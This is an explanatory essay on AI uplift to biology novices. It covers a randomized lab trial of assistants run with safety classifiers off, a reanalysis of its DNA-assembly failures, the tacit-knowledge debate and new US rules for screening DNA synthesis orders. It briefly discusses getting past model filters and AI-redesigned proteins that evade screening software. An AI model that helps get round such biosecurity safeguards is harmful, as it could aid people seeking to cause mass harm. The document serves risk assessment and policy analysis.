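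*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports on 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates and half were from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology on average than the non-STEM participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tests.

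Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and can't reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher, and they had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

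The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so it was presumably still in place, but the models would have had little reason to refuse questions about ordinary biology with harmless materials. The trial therefore measured how useful nearly unblocked help was. It can't show whether safeguards would have withheld any of that help, or how easily a novice could get past them. It does set a rough upper limit on how useful leaked answers from models of that generation could be, at least for this kind of work, because getting past a filter doesn't make an answer more useful.

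Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. In the AI group, four of 77 people completed all three, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's plain-language summary, also gives the results for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
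| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA, a chemical relative of DNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

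### Little uplift, or too few successes to detect it?

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. But so few people finished in either group that one or two lucky participants could change the result. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

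The study of the core tasks could have detected an effect as large as the one in the computer-based study, where AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by the same amount, about 17 people in the AI group would have completed them, instead of four.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A novice with a 20% chance of success without AI would then have a 28% chance with it, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

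The model estimated an advantage of 1.42 on each of three tasks but only 1.32 on the core sequence. The advantage did not multiply across the tasks to almost 2.9, perhaps because mostly the same capable people tend to succeed at every task.

The strongest sign that the models helped is how far people got before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 21 results aren't independent evidence. Still, they suggest that the models helped people get started and keep going, which could matter more over a year than over eight weeks.

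Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense because watching someone do manual work may teach more than reading about it. Heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

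Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". He thinks the results should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, the other senior author, cautions against dismissing the fact that some novices made a virus. Going by the percentages in the table, about 23 of the 153 novices did so without a teacher, and about nine of those 23 didn't have AI either.

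The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants treat the tasks separately. The Hindustan Times adds that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help someone make a virus that causes disease, or keep production going long enough to make a weapon. But the participants were paid by the hour and had to stop after eight weeks, and an attacker might be far more persistent.

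### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of why the AI group did so badly at assembling DNA. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection, and then a suitable method. Those choices require reasoning, and a chatbot should be much better at helping with that than with manual skill.

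In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then completed the task, so clumsiness or inexperience in the laboratory looked like the main obstacle.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many of the 56 had asked for several materials, including the right ones. Participants' notebooks showed what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong materials, and four used the right materials but the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). By the original count, the hands-on success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

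Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' wrong advice may partly explain the low uplift. They say models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes identified in their analysis, and that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift.

The recount makes it hard to treat the original result as a pure test of manual skill. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still failed. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others wouldn't have matched their 41% success rate even with perfect advice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how the others would have done. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it made the two groups comparable at the start, before anyone had chosen materials or a method.

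If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. With perfect advice, the AI group might therefore have been about 1.8 times as likely to complete this task as the internet-only group, instead of slightly less likely. This rough estimate is generous, and even so, about two thirds of the AI group would not have completed the task.

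It would also help to know how often the internet-only group used the wrong materials. If they did so about as often, choosing the right ones may have been hard for any beginner, and the models didn't make it easier. If they did so less often, the models' confident answers may have misled the people using them.

The claim about 2026 models is plausible because anyone with the list of materials can check the answer on a computer. Torres had also noticed by May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent convincing but wrong DNA sequences. However, a correct answer to a researcher's question doesn't show that a novice would ask the right question, believe the answer and follow it. Showing that takes another trial, and by early November nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, though Active Site had scheduled the results of a follow-up for late 2026.

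Other evidence on the newer models is mixed. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level experts write better plans for complex virology experiments, and do so much faster. Yet every plan contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, suggests that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI than novices do, which would make a trial of beginners a poor measure of the wider risk.

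*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiment to run next. This test is separate from the LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used. Five models received the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and their choices were compared with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although they often could after a one-sentence hint.

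An expert can supply that hint, but a novice usually can't. The test is small and comes from Gamow Labs, a start-up looking for partners in this field. The tasks are also real research decisions, which are harder than following an established method. Even so, the results suggest that a model can have the knowledge a novice needs without offering it at the right moment.

### Is practical skill a real barrier?

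Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism often point to tacit knowledge, biologists' term for skill that comes mainly from practice and is hard to write down or teach. They argue that even if a chatbot explains an experiment in perfect detail, a beginner will still ruin it.

SecureBio challenged this in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a full procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose failures that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a serious barrier, but think the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it.

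They also point out that many people already have the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and even secondary-school students enter competitions to engineer living things. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work after a fair number of mistakes.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, is less worried. He told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent isn't as simple as having its genetic material and hoping for a virus.

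Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, adds that chatbots pose a particular problem because someone who needs their help can't tell when their advice is bad. Anthropic relies on a similar point when it objects that plausible text falls far short of what someone would need to act.

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because laboratories usually pass on the skill in person, so the result supports SecureBio's claim about basic techniques. But only 12% of that group produced the harmless virus, which Active Site says is generally simpler to make than influenza. Since most participants were students and half were from biological subjects, this low success rate weakens the argument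 that a biology education makes the whole job easy.

The participants had 156 hours in all, but SecureBio itself estimates that running a whole procedure reliably can take months. Their failure therefore doesn't show whether they would have succeeded with a few more months or would still have failed after years. A six-month trial could distinguish between these possibilities, but it would be expensive.

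The main disagreement is whether causing mass harm requires expert judgement or only competent routine work. Outsiders can't easily check SecureBio's answer, because describing the simplest route in enough detail to prove it would be dangerous. Virologists who consider the task hard may also be thinking of their own demanding work rather than the easiest way to cause harm, which is SecureBio's concern.

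AI may also affect different kinds of tacit knowledge unequally. Jia and colleagues distinguish physical skill, such as muscle memory, from judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't. A text-based chatbot can do little about physical skill, but troubleshooting advice consists of this kind of judgement, and models have quickly improved at it on written tests. If this is right, AI will weaken the barrier of expert judgement before the barrier of manual skill, which people can already overcome with a few weeks of practice.

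### Checking who orders DNA

Some barriers work regardless of what information a chatbot provides, and the most important is probably screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

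Active Site gave its participants everything they needed, so its trial didn't test whether they could obtain the materials themselves. Someone acting alone would have to do that as well as the laboratory work. Suppliers' screening applies equally to a person who used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. A supplier also has better evidence than a chatbot, since it knows exactly what the customer wants to buy and where to send it.

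Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised genetic material and showed how easily the technology could be misused. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. In April 2024, the White House told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen, according to the US government's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page, published by ASPR. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

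The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will red-team suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

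The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and applies only to recipients of federal research money. A novice working alone almost certainly has no federal grant, so the new rules will hinder that person only if suppliers screen every customer. Companies that sell to both federally funded and private customers may well do so, because running two systems is awkward. NTI warns that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

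*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises the reactions that *Science* collected to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, who had shown the New York Times his conversations with chatbots, said the rules would make misuse harder and hoped companies would extend them to everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only the United States and only newly sold machines, and that there are other ways to alter DNA.

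Two bills in Congress could close the largest gap by covering suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The bills have unusual backing. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Recommending this safeguard is convenient for AI companies because another industry has to run it, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Careful manufacturers stand to gain from a law that stops competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

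ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has included nucleic acid synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain and New Zealand and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That would depend on the United States requiring screening for its whole market.

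DNA screening has the same weakness as chatbot safeguards, because a buyer can look for the most lenient supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both targets, some suppliers will miss dangerous sequences, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep a bad actor from working out which suppliers those are. Shopping around is harder with DNA suppliers than with chatbots, because trying a second chatbot is free, while a second DNA order means another payment and another chance of being reported to the police.

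The software also needs constant maintenance. In 2025, researchers found that AI could redesign some dangerous proteins so that screening programs no longer recognised them. They tested this only on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. A novice probably couldn't manage such a redesign alone, but the finding shows that a list of known dangers goes out of date.

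Screening DNA orders also does nothing about poisons, the subject of most of the questions OpenAI found in the cases the Wall Street Journal described. RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and also wants misuse detection, deterrence and controls on access to materials, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Gronvall would put more money into vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would save lives in a natural outbreak as well as after an attack.
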